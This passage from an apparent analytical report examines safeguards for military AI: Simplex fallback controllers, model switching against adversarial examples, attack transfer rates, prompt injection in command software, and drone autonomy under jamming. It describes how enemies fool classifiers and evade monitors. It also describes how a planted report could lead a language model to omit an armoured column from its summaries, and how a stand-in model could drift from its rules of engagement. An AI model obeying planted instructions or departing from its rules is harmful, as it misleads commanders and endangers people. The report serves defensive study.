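4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

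The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan, such as every aircraft flying in its own circle, and the decision module replaces each safe plan only with another safe plan. The system therefore always has a safe plan, however badly the two controllers perform.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle. They compared it with neural networks based on a collision avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less in a four-aircraft test where both systems were safe. The networks alone pushed the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box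 Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

The system's safety now depends on the decision module and its model of the aircraft. The module can allow for sensor errors by checking every state the system might be in, and in a test with seven simulated robots this check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. But the engineers have to set a maximum error size for the check, and a spoofer can exceed whatever maximum they choose.

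### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) tested Simplex on real machines in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. They ran the neural network and the safety software on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Only the safety software controlled the motors. The separation is meant to stop an intruder in the network's software from reaching the decision module.

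The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a motor-driven arm. A small neural network kept it upright, with a standard linear controller as the baseline. The decision module calculated an instability index,

xᵀPx,

where x lists how far the angles and speeds are from perfect balance, and P is a matrix chosen so that the baseline can recover from any state with an index below 1. The baseline took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell below 0.1. After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability. The baseline steadied it, and the network resumed.

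To save computing time, the decision module checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could in principle move the system out of the recoverable set in a single step. They relied on a cautious estimate of that set, and the problem never arose in their tests.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. As obstacles came closer, the safety software limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. To simulate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands from outside. The rover swerved more, but the software slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, and it reached the end without an emergency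 stop.

These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rates. Nesti and colleagues concede that their attack may not count as a proper cyber-attack. It changed only the speed, which is what the safety software limits. They also did not test an evasion attack on the camera, which the rover used only to spot a marker at the end of the corridor. Both the network and the safety software measured distances with a lidar, a laser scanner. The paper notes that an obstacle would appear too far away only if the lidar malfunctioned or someone spoofed it. It leaves that case aside, although the same weakness takes the drone over the line.

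The rover's designers also made the side zones smaller, because cautious limits at the sides would have caused repeated, needless stops in the corridor, which was about two metres wide.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

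Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as a Simplex system in which the pilot is the advanced controller. The baseline controller performs a single manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began that manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path reaches a safety buffer around the terrain on a digital map. The manoeuvre ends as soon as the aircraft is clear, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

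The designers unexpectedly ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example. It also stays off if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off partly solves the problem of false position estimates, but only if the system can tell that the data are false.

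To keep the system from interfering, the designers studied when pilots would act on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that a manoeuvre is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which they can do. They can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

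Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says in *Auto GCAS* that the automatic ground collision avoidance system grew out of nearly three decades of research. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also says that crashes into terrain cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019.

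This is strong evidence that a simple controller can rescue a complex system in service. However, the evidence comes from accidents, and every rescue depended on the aircraft's position data and terrain map, which an enemy might try to falsify.

### Why target recognition is different

Auto GCAS works because height, speed and terrain are measurable, and because one simple manoeuvre prevents most crashes. Some learned vision systems also meet these conditions. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a project by the aerospace company Collins for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for instance by using only morning images and then testing it in the afternoon. Monitors estimated the aircraft's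 position from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and slowed or stopped the aircraft when it strayed.

An altimeter or a gyroscope cannot measure whether a truck is military. Most of the patrol drone's evidence is in the image, so a program that checked the classifier's answer would have to recognise trucks itself. It would probably be another classifier, and just as hard to verify. Cofer raises this as a potential problem for the whole approach and asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

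The decision module also cannot calculate the last safe moment to switch before a classifier makes an error. It can do this for a boundary because the drone approaches it gradually, but a classifier can be right in one frame and wrong in the next, and a wrong label does not bring the drone closer to any measurable limit.

The obvious baseline is to hold fire. This is easy to verify and prevents a wrong strike, but it finds no targets and, like withdrawing the ship's gun, can leave a crew exposed. Missile defence is an easier case because an object's speed and course are strong evidence of what it is. A simple rule based on radar measurements might serve as a fallback there, though it could still mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

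Command software has a similar problem. If a headquarters stops trusting a language model's summaries, it can go back to the original reports. That fallback is simple and restores anything the model left out, but the staff then have to read everything, including any false reports the enemy has planted.

Simple rules can still limit the harm from a wrong identification. A short program can lock the patrol drone's munition outside a permitted area, outside set hours, or within a certain distance of friendly troops. Engineers can verify these rules because the rules don't depend on camera images. Inside the permitted area, though, the classifier could still present a civilian truck to the operator as a tank. A lock that depends on position is also vulnerable to spoofing, as the boundary is, so a 60-metre spoofing error could unlock the munition up to 60 metres outside the permitted area.

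## Does switching to another AI model help?

The Simplex architecture falls back on a short, verified program, but no such program can recognise a truck, so it offers little when an enemy attacks a drone's classifier. The other way to keep the drone's ability to recognise objects is to switch to a second AI model. How much switching helps depends mostly on transfer, the tendency of an attack made against one model to fool other models too. In published tests, the share of attacks that transferred ranged from under 1% to 96%, depending on how the models differed and how hard the attackers tried.

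### Several models and a specialist to swap them

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) proposed a way to organise such switches on the battlefield. Two of them work for the contractor ASRC Federal and the third for the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. They object to giving every weapon of a type a copy of the same model, because an attack that works on one weapon will work on all of them, and the soldiers using them often can't change how the model behaves.

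Combat AI has been compared to the elephants of ancient armies. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders set pigs on fire and drove them among his elephants, which panicked and fled. Antigonus later kept pigs with his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. Retraining a model after an attack is a similar remedy and also comes too late for the battle in progress.

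Their alternative has four parts:

- Several models with different architectures or training data run at the same time, so that people can compare their outputs.
- Specialist operators watch the models and swap in another when one goes wrong. They can also hand over to rule-based software or turn the AI off. The soldiers supervise the weapons and leave the models to the operators.
- An AI stand-in learns by observing the operators, and takes over their job when jamming or something else cuts the link.
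- A rule-based failsafe tracks the AI's behaviour and how long it has gone without human supervision. When either passes a set limit, the failsafe takes over and can withdraw the weapon from the battle.

While the link works, a person makes the switch, so the speed of the response depends on how quickly people can take over. Only the stand-in and the failsafe are automated responses.

The stand-in model looks like the weakest part. It imitates operators' past choices, so it has the fewest relevant examples when the enemy does something new. Feldman and colleagues concede that such a model can drift away from the rules of engagement, so they add the failsafe. But withdrawing the weapon, like holding fire, gives up the capability the extra models were supposed to preserve.

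They also suggest that a weapon could carry models with different purposes, including one that avoids contact with the enemy and, for "very special conditions", one with unrestricted targeting. They want such changes to stay under direct human control and expire after a time. Even so, if a weapon carries an unrestricted model, a mistaken or malicious switch could change what it will attack as well as how well it detects targets.

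*War Elephants* argues from history and design and reports no experiments. Feldman and colleagues expect a varied set of models to make it much harder for an enemy to disable every weapon at once. How much harder depends on how well attacks transfer from one model to another.

### How much of an attack carries over?

Suppose an enemy's patterns cause classifier A to misclassify 200 of 1,000 altered images. If classifier B also misclassifies 120 of those 200 (60%), switching to B corrects the other 80, or 40% of A's errors.

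Switching would help much more if B's errors were independent of A's. If B also failed on 20% of the images, it would then misread only 40 of the 200 that A misread, and switching would correct the other 160, or 80%.

In general, let a be the share of attacks that fool A, and let t be the transfer rate, the share of those that also fool B. The share of attacks that fools both models is

a × t,

and switching rescues 1 − t of A's failures. With 60% transfer, the enemy's success rate falls from 20% to 12%. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected 4%.

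The drone must also notice that it should switch. If its monitor catches a share d of the attacks that fool A, and catches the transferable ones as often as the rest, the rescued share is

d × (1 − t).

With a monitor that catches 40%, switching rescues 16% of A's failures, or 32 images out of 200.

A drone doesn't need a separate monitor if it runs both models all the time and compares their labels. The models disagree in the 80 cases where B is right. In the 120 cases where the attack fools both, they may well agree on the same wrong label, and then nothing triggers a response. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, so the drone needs either a third model to break the tie or a rule, such as keeping the munition locked until the models agree.

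Adding spare models helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If 60% of the images that fool model A also fool each of two spares, and the spares fail independently, 36% of them would fool both. The true figure is likely to be higher, because an image that has fooled two models probably has some feature that fools models in general.

### What makes two models usefully different?

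The smallest useful difference between a model and its replacement is a new training run. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) tested this in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and German road signs. For each collection, they altered images until every one fooled the original classifier, then trained a new classifier with the same architecture. The altered images fooled the new classifier 7% of the time for digits and road signs, and 17% of the time for photographs.

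Those rates are far below the 60% in the example, so even a retrained copy seems worth having. However, the researchers kept the alterations to the photographs as small as possible so that people wouldn't notice them. When they allowed larger alterations, more of the attacks carried over. An enemy who paints a truck to fool a drone may not care whether people notice the paint, so the low rates are probably close to the defender's best case.

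Switching to a model trained on different data should help more than switching to one with a different architecture, because two classifiers that learned from the same pictures may rely on the same cues. Different data also helps against poisoning, unless both datasets contain the same false examples. A different architecture changes how the model processes a picture, but it doesn't remove a flaw in the training data.

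A second model is harder to fool with the same disguise if it uses a different sensor. Paint alters what an ordinary camera records, but a warm engine still shows up in infrared. To fool both sensors, the enemy must disguise both the vehicle's colour and its heat. The second sensor adds weight and cost, and it may be worse at telling one vehicle from another. It also doesn't protect against an intruder who can change the labels after both classifiers have produced them.

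### Pools of changing models

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested "moving target" classifiers, which keep a pool of models and either vary which one they use or replace the whole pool from time to time. An attack prepared against one model may therefore reach a different one.

Song and colleagues built such a pool from a single factory model:

1. The system adds random changes to the factory model's internal weights.
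2. It retrains the altered model on the original data, which takes less time than training from scratch. It repeats this until it has 20 models.
3. All 20 models classify each image, and the majority label wins.
4. If too few of them agree, the system treats the image as an attack. In one mode, it then asks a person to classify the image.

A 280-gram computer board produced 20 models for recognizing road signs in about 45 minutes, so each vehicle could make its own set. That would suit military drones, because if an enemy captured one and studied its models, the others would still have different ones.

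With suitable settings, the vote gave the right label for 98% of attack images, for both photographs and road signs. Disagreement among three models revealed about half the attacks, and disagreement among 20 revealed more than 90%. Most attacks that caused no disagreement were harmless. In a separate test with 20 newly trained models, 99.5% of the attack images on which all the models agreed had fooled none of them.

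Models also disagree about clean images, which causes false alarms. When the system treated any disagreement as an attack, it flagged more than 20% of clean photographs. When it accepted images on which 60% of the models agreed, it flagged 5–10% of them. For road signs, one setting gave near-perfect protection with a 4% false-alarm rate, so a person would have to check one clean sign in 25. That result assumes the person never makes a mistake.

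Running 20 models on each image also takes time. Song and colleagues reduced this time by starting with three randomly chosen models and adding others only while the answers conflicted. They used three to eight models on average, which cut the running time to 20% to 50% of the time for all 20, with little loss of protection.

For these results, the attacker prepared every image against the factory model and none against the vote. The pool would also do little about poisoning, because every model in it starts from the same factory model and trains on the same data.

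Amich and colleagues, whose detector sends unfamiliar images to hardened models, tested a system that replaces its pool of ten models with a new pool after every 1,000 images. Under four kinds of attack on colour photographs, the system was right 45–75% of the time, compared with 1–39% for a single undefended model. It lost about four percentage points of accuracy on clean colour photographs.

They then tested whether replacing the pool stops an attack that has already worked. They developed attacks by repeatedly querying one pool, then tried the successful ones on the next four pools. About 13% still worked on handwritten digits, compared with about 79% on photographs.

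The gap between that 79% and the 17% in Song and colleagues' tests on photographs has at least two likely causes. Amich and colleagues allowed larger alterations, and all their pools descended from one base model. A military designer should probably plan for something closer to 79%, since vehicles look more like the photographs than like digits and the enemy doesn't need to keep its alterations small. The 1,000-image limit is also meant for an attacker who can keep querying the system, which is hard to do with a drone in flight.

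Changing models was tested harder in malware detectors, which sort harmful programs from harmless ones. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked four defences that change models. One was an earlier version of Amich and colleagues' system, and another made its pool of models the same way as Song and colleagues. The researchers prepared malicious files that fooled their own practice models, then counted how many also fooled the defence, which in effect gives a transfer rate.

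| Collection | Average across attack methods | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Android, older | 56% | 96.3% |
| Android, newer | 50.3% | 96.1% |
| Windows | 12.9% | 42.3% |

The Windows figures are lower because the attackers could change those files in fewer ways. When they could instead query the defence directly, their average success was 69–90% across all the defences compared, including some with fixed models. Most of the changing defences did no better than a single model with extra training on attacks.

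Switching between models often achieved little by itself. In three of the four defences, a file that got through once got through on all 100 repeat attempts. The fourth, StratDef, switches between deliberately dissimilar models, and repeat attempts against it succeeded 53–95% of the time, depending on the collection. StratDef generally resisted attacks best. Fewer than 1% of the prepared files fooled it on the newer Android collection, although repeated queries worked better against it. These results support Feldman and colleagues on variety, and suggest that a large pool of near-copies is a poor substitute for it.

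Rashid and Such also tested a fixed group of models that rejected a file as malicious if any one model flagged it. The group resisted attack well but raised many false alarms. If a drone likewise reports a vehicle as military when any one of its models does, the enemy has to fool all of them to hide a tank, but the operator has to look at more civilian trucks. If the drone unlocks its munition only when every model classifies the target as military, a wrong strike becomes less likely, but the enemy can keep the munition locked by fooling just one model.

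All three groups tested different models on the same input, so their results don't show how much a second sensor would add. They do cast doubt on the simplest version of model switching, in which a drone detects an attack and replaces one camera-based classifier with a near-copy.

### Language models in command software

Headquarters staff who suspect their language model has obeyed a planted instruction can send the question to a second model. If that model is already running and approved, routing software can switch to it within seconds.

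If the attack is in the input, switching models passes it to the second model. An altered image may exploit details specific to one classifier and so fail against another, but a second language model can read a prompt injection as easily as the first and may follow it too. If both models then leave the same armoured column out of their summaries, staff may take the agreement as confirmation that the summaries are complete.

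Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that some models resist injections much better than others, so switching to a more resistant one should help. But a designer needs to know how often an injection that works on one model also works on the next, and those tests don't show that.

The two models may share more than the documents. Software often passes the earlier conversation to the replacement model so that the user doesn't have to start again, and that conversation may contain the injection or a summary the first model distorted. Both models may also use the same standing instructions, search the same database and have permission to use the same tools. A safer switch leaves out the suspicious document, discards whatever the first model wrote, and starts again from the original reports. This takes longer, and the monitor has to identify the right document.

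Two products may even use the same underlying model under different names. Then the switch changes very little.

Before anyone can rely on a replacement, someone must also test it on the actual task, and the network's owners must clear it. Testing is needed because staff have written instructions for the old model and learned how it behaves. The new one may respond to the same instructions differently, refuse different requests or format its answers in a way that other software can't read. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model reached the US military's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. In the platform's launch plans of December 2025, officials had said that these models would soon follow Google's Gemini. The delay of almost nine months may have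 had several causes, but it shows that a model can be commercially available long before the military can use it.

### How long did the Pentagon take to replace Claude?

In 2026, the US Department of Defense replaced Claude, Anthropic's language model, across its classified systems. The cause was a contract dispute rather than an enemy attack, but the replacement is still useful evidence of how long a large military organisation needs to switch models.

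Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts and analyses intelligence. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department rejected those terms and argued that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

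In late February 2026, President Trump announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company (The Nightly, *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*).

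The department had used two different laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts, with different results. Vincent reported that in August a federal district judge called the designation and the department's actions against the company "illegal and baseless". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a ruling for the department on 25 September.

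The replacement went more slowly than the department had planned:

- On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- In early June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described.
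- On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his remarks.
- On 5 October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of that report, explains that the department had aimed for the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems.

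From the designation to the BBC's report, the whole change took a little over seven months.

Accounts of when Maven itself switched are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". A BBC report, reprinted in Spanish by El Observador as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, presents Maven's move to other models as part of the change in October. If Michael is right, Maven probably switched between late April (based on Stanley's estimate) and July, two to five months after the designation. Both accounts could be true if most of Maven's users moved early and a few connected functions took longer, but neither account establishes this.

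Switching after a successful attack would be harder in one important way, because a headquarters might have to stop using the old model at once. The department had six months' notice, and Claude kept working while engineers prepared its successors. However, much of the seven months probably went on work that an army can do in advance, such as choosing suppliers, clearing their models and reconnecting software. The episode is therefore better evidence of how long a switch takes without a spare ready than of how quickly a prepared switch could happen.

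Michael drew a similar lesson. He said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because the leading supplier changes from month to month and a single supplier might fall behind. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, and Vincent reports no test results to support the comparison. Buying from several suppliers to get the best performance may also bring in models that resist different attacks, but only tests can show whether it does.

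### Wei and Shu's case for replaceable models

Peng Wei and Wesley Shu used the dispute to argue for a different architecture. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, they contend that a state loses part of its authority over military decisions when it builds its work around a model that a private company controls, even if the company has no bad intentions. The supplier can build its own restrictions into the model, change it in an update, or withdraw it, and may keep records that the user can't inspect. Over time, staff adapt their expectations to what the model will and won't do.

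They propose treating models as replaceable parts. Commercial models would analyse material and produce summaries or options. State-owned software would control which model gets each task, when to use a fallback, which outputs are acceptable and when a person must approve. It would also log the model's version, its instructions and what people did with the result.

Several features of the design would make a switch faster. The software converts every model's output into a common format, so the programs that use the output don't depend on one supplier's format. The approval rules are kept outside the models, so they remain in force when a model changes. Operators can hold a model at a known version or return to an earlier one. Returning to an earlier version could help against an attack that came in through an update, if the earlier version is clean.

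Wei and Shu also want designers to specify what the system does when no approved model is available. Stopping may be safer than continuing without checks, but they consider it brittle if nothing can replace the model. They propose that buyers ask whether the mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Maven did poorly by that standard in March 2026, when the move to another model was still more than a month from starting.

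The argument is conceptual and concerns suppliers more than enemies. A replacement model that solves a contract problem may not solve a security problem, because it can still receive the planted report. The state-owned software also becomes a valuable target, since an intruder who controls it could send every task to the weakest model or block the switch.

Making models easier to replace also raises a political objection, because it leaves suppliers less able to insist on limits to how the state uses their models. Wei and Shu assume that the state should set those limits, while Anthropic's position was that a supplier may set some of them. Whether weakening suppliers is an advantage depends partly on how far one trusts the state's own rules.

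## How should a system reduce its own autonomy?

A drone under attack can give up some of its permissions instead of switching models, which makes sense even when nobody has identified the attack. However, most reductions in autonomy return a decision to a person, and jamming can cut the drone off from that person. Armed forces have dealt with this in opposite ways. A 2012 US rule barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. In the war in Ukraine, some drones have extra autonomy so that they can finish an attack after the link fails.

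### Seven ways for a drone to do less

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selecting new targets | People and vehicles the classifier might now misidentify | New threats go unreported | The target already picked has moved or changed |
| Hold fire | Anyone a wrong strike would hit | The chance to stop a real attack | Troops depend on the weapon for their defence |
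| Shrink the permitted area | People outside the smaller area | Coverage of the rest of the road | A false position puts the area in the wrong place |
| Loiter | The chance to resume the mission | Battery life | Air defences are within range |
| Return | The drone and its data | The rest of the patrol | The drone's position is false |
| Land | People below, from an uncontrolled crash | Usually the drone | Traffic, civilians or enemy troops are underneath |
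| Shut down | Everyone, from an intruder's commands | Every function, including steering | The drone is in the air |

The operator picks the patrol drone's targets, so the mildest option here is for the classifier to stop proposing new vehicles. The drone may still continue with a truck the operator picked before the alarm, but this is reasonable only while the truck stays in view and nothing around it changes. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the drone should also hold fire.

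Shrinking the area a drone patrols can improve its surveillance of the area that remains. Suppose the drone flies up and down 30 kilometres of road at 20 metres a second, so a round trip takes 50 minutes. If the software confines it to the 5 kilometres around a bridge, a round trip takes about 8 minutes. An enemy column could cross elsewhere unseen, but it would have trouble reaching the bridge unnoticed.

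A drone can't loiter indefinitely. If it can fly for 60 minutes, has already flown 25, needs 20 to get home and keeps 5 in reserve, it can loiter for 10. After that it must return or land, so the engineer has to choose between them before the flight.

Shutting down is the only option that reliably stops an intruder from flying the drone, and it requires a separate circuit to cut the motors, because the intruder may control the software that would otherwise do it. But a drone that loses power at 100 metres hits the ground at up to 44 metres a second with its munition aboard. Shutting down is easier to accept for command software, because no aircraft crashes as a result. Command software also has milder options. A language model can keep summarising reports after it loses permission to send messages or search other databases, and network defence software can recommend blocking a computer instead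 of blocking it.

A later option in the list of seven isn't always safer than an earlier one. If the enemy has fooled only the classifier, the drone can hold fire and keep filming. If the enemy has jammed only the radio, the drone can fly home. If the enemy is spoofing satellite navigation, flying home may take the drone to the wrong place, so it would do better to navigate by its internal sensors or land while it still has a rough estimate of its position. When the monitor can't distinguish these attacks, locking the munition is a sensible start, because it has little effect on the drone's patrol and doesn't depend on position.

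More modes also require more testing. A system with normal operation and seven reduced modes has 56 possible direct changes between modes, and testers would have to check each one that the software permits. An engineer might reasonably settle for three or four modes.

### When should the drone get its autonomy back?

Suppose the drone locks its munition whenever its satellite position and its internal estimate differ by more than 200 metres, and unlocks it whenever they differ by less. A difference that stays near 200 metres makes the drone flicker between modes. A second, stricter threshold for unlocking prevents this:

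| Time (seconds) | Difference (metres) | One threshold at 200 | Lock above 200, unlock below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 10 | 210 | Locked | Locked |
| 20 | 195 | Unlocked | Locked |
| 30 | 205 | Locked | Locked |
| 40 | 198 | Unlocked | Locked |
| 50 | 140 | Unlocked | Locked |
| 60 | 90 | Unlocked | Unlocked |

With one threshold, the munition changes state four times in 40 seconds, although the evidence of spoofing is almost as strong at 195 metres as at 205. The operator can't rely on it being either ready or safe. With two thresholds, the method Phan and colleagues used on their rover, it changes state only twice.

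The gap between the thresholds should be much larger than the ordinary noise in the measurement. But if it is too large, one false alarm can keep the drone restricted for most of a patrol.

A waiting time helps with signals that come and go. The drone might restore its permissions only after the radio link has worked for 30 seconds without a break. If the enemy jams the link for 20 seconds in every minute, the drone still flickers, because it regains its full permissions for 10 seconds each minute. With a 60-second wait it never regains them, so a jammer that is off two-thirds of the time keeps the drone restricted. Any waiting time leaves the drone open to one of these two problems.

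It is also hard to know how long a monitor must stay quiet before the danger has passed. The monitor in the earlier example stays quiet in 5% of windows during an attack and in 99% of normal ones, so each quiet window multiplies the odds of an attack by

0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.05.

Two alarms had raised the probability of an attack to 90%. Two quiet windows bring it below 5%, the level at which the patrol drone locks its munition. The monitor's detection rate might fall to 40% against an enemy who has studied it, with false alarms in 5% of normal windows. Each quiet window then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the same fall in probability takes 12 windows. Even 12 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the windows are independent and that the enemy hasn't paused.

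Software should therefore restore some permissions by itself and leave others to a person. If the drone wrongly resumes its normal patrol route, it may waste time or, at worst, be lost, but someone may die if it wrongly unlocks its munition. So the drone could return to its route automatically but keep the munition locked until the operator has looked at the video and unlocked the munition.

The operator's release should also expire, since a judgement about one stretch of road at noon is a poor guide to another stretch an hour later. The failsafe that Feldman and colleagues proposed similarly limits how long a weapon may go without supervision.

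### What if jamming removes the human?

Human release requires a human in contact with the drone. Jamming is an attack and therefore a reason to reduce autonomy, but it also cuts off the person who would take over. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safes that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On a jammed drone, such a fail-safe can't give anyone control until the link returns.

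The designer therefore has to decide before the flight what the drone may do alone. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons set a restrictive rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. They had to be designed so that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

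This rule covered only the choice of targets. It allowed a drone to finish attacking a target that the operator had picked before the link failed, and did not require the drone to return or land.

People still cite the rule, but the 2023 directive that replaced the 2012 text omits the sentence. The replacement paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special review by senior officials if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new wording as a clarification that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review. On his reading, a drone designed to start choosing targets when the enemy jams it would need senior approval.

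The practical change may be small, because the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its rules. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a weapon must not do when communications fail. The nearest surviving Department of Defense requirement is more general. A weapon must complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match its operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get input, so it would have to break off if it couldn't stay within those limits, but this requirement doesn't make it stop just because it has lost its link.

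The directive may change again, because the White House's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, as Just Security notes. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would reduce that risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

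Even the old sentence left a difficult case open. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The crew could ask if the link were working, but under jamming the software needs a rule set in advance. The cautious rule is that a selection lapses when the group the operator selected no longer exists.

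### Adding autonomy when the link fails

The opposite approach is to give the drone enough autonomy to continue without its operator. In terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone's software then uses the camera to steer to it. Jamming during the last part of the flight therefore no longer protects the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target this way after losing contact, although operators gave up control only for the final dive.

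Drones in the war in Ukraine have gone further. The drones in Operation Spiderweb could also identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision and detonate on impact, although operators made the final selection. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, is an autonomous attack drone. It can operate without a radio link and can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. That account comes from Russia's enemy, and it covers the drone's capabilities rather than how often it has chosen its own targets in combat.

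Even after an attack, it can be hard to establish what a drone did on its own. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out the drone's strike missions.

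The evidence that armies want the extra autonomy is stronger than the evidence of how much it helps. Sofia and colleagues associate AI-enabled navigation with substantially more effective missions, but they rely on a European Union policy roadmap and give no hit rate. Spiderweb shows that the approach can work against aircraft on known airfields. Those aircraft are large, distinctive and often stationary, so the operation is a poor guide to attacks on a road where military and civilian trucks look alike. A fair comparison would count every drone launched at similar targets under similar jamming, with and without guidance, and would include strikes on the wrong target.

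An invented example shows where the gain would come from. Of 100 attack drones, 40 keep their link and 80% of those hit, for 32 hits. Jamming cuts off the other 60. Operators had already assigned targets to 40 of those, but not to the remaining 20. Without terminal guidance, all 60 miss. If guidance succeeds 70% of the time, the 40 drones with targets score 28 more hits, bringing the total to 60 hits. The remaining 20 can attack only if their software chooses a target, which would add 14 hits at the same success rate.

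In this example, two-thirds of the possible gain comes from guidance onto targets that people have selected, which the 2012 American rule allowed. The rule conflicts with full autonomy only over the 20 drones that lost contact too early.

The enemy can change these proportions by jamming farther from the target. If 40 drones lose contact before they have a target and 20 lose it afterwards, guidance adds 14 hits, while letting the software choose targets could add 28. Longer-range jamming therefore increases the military benefit of turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

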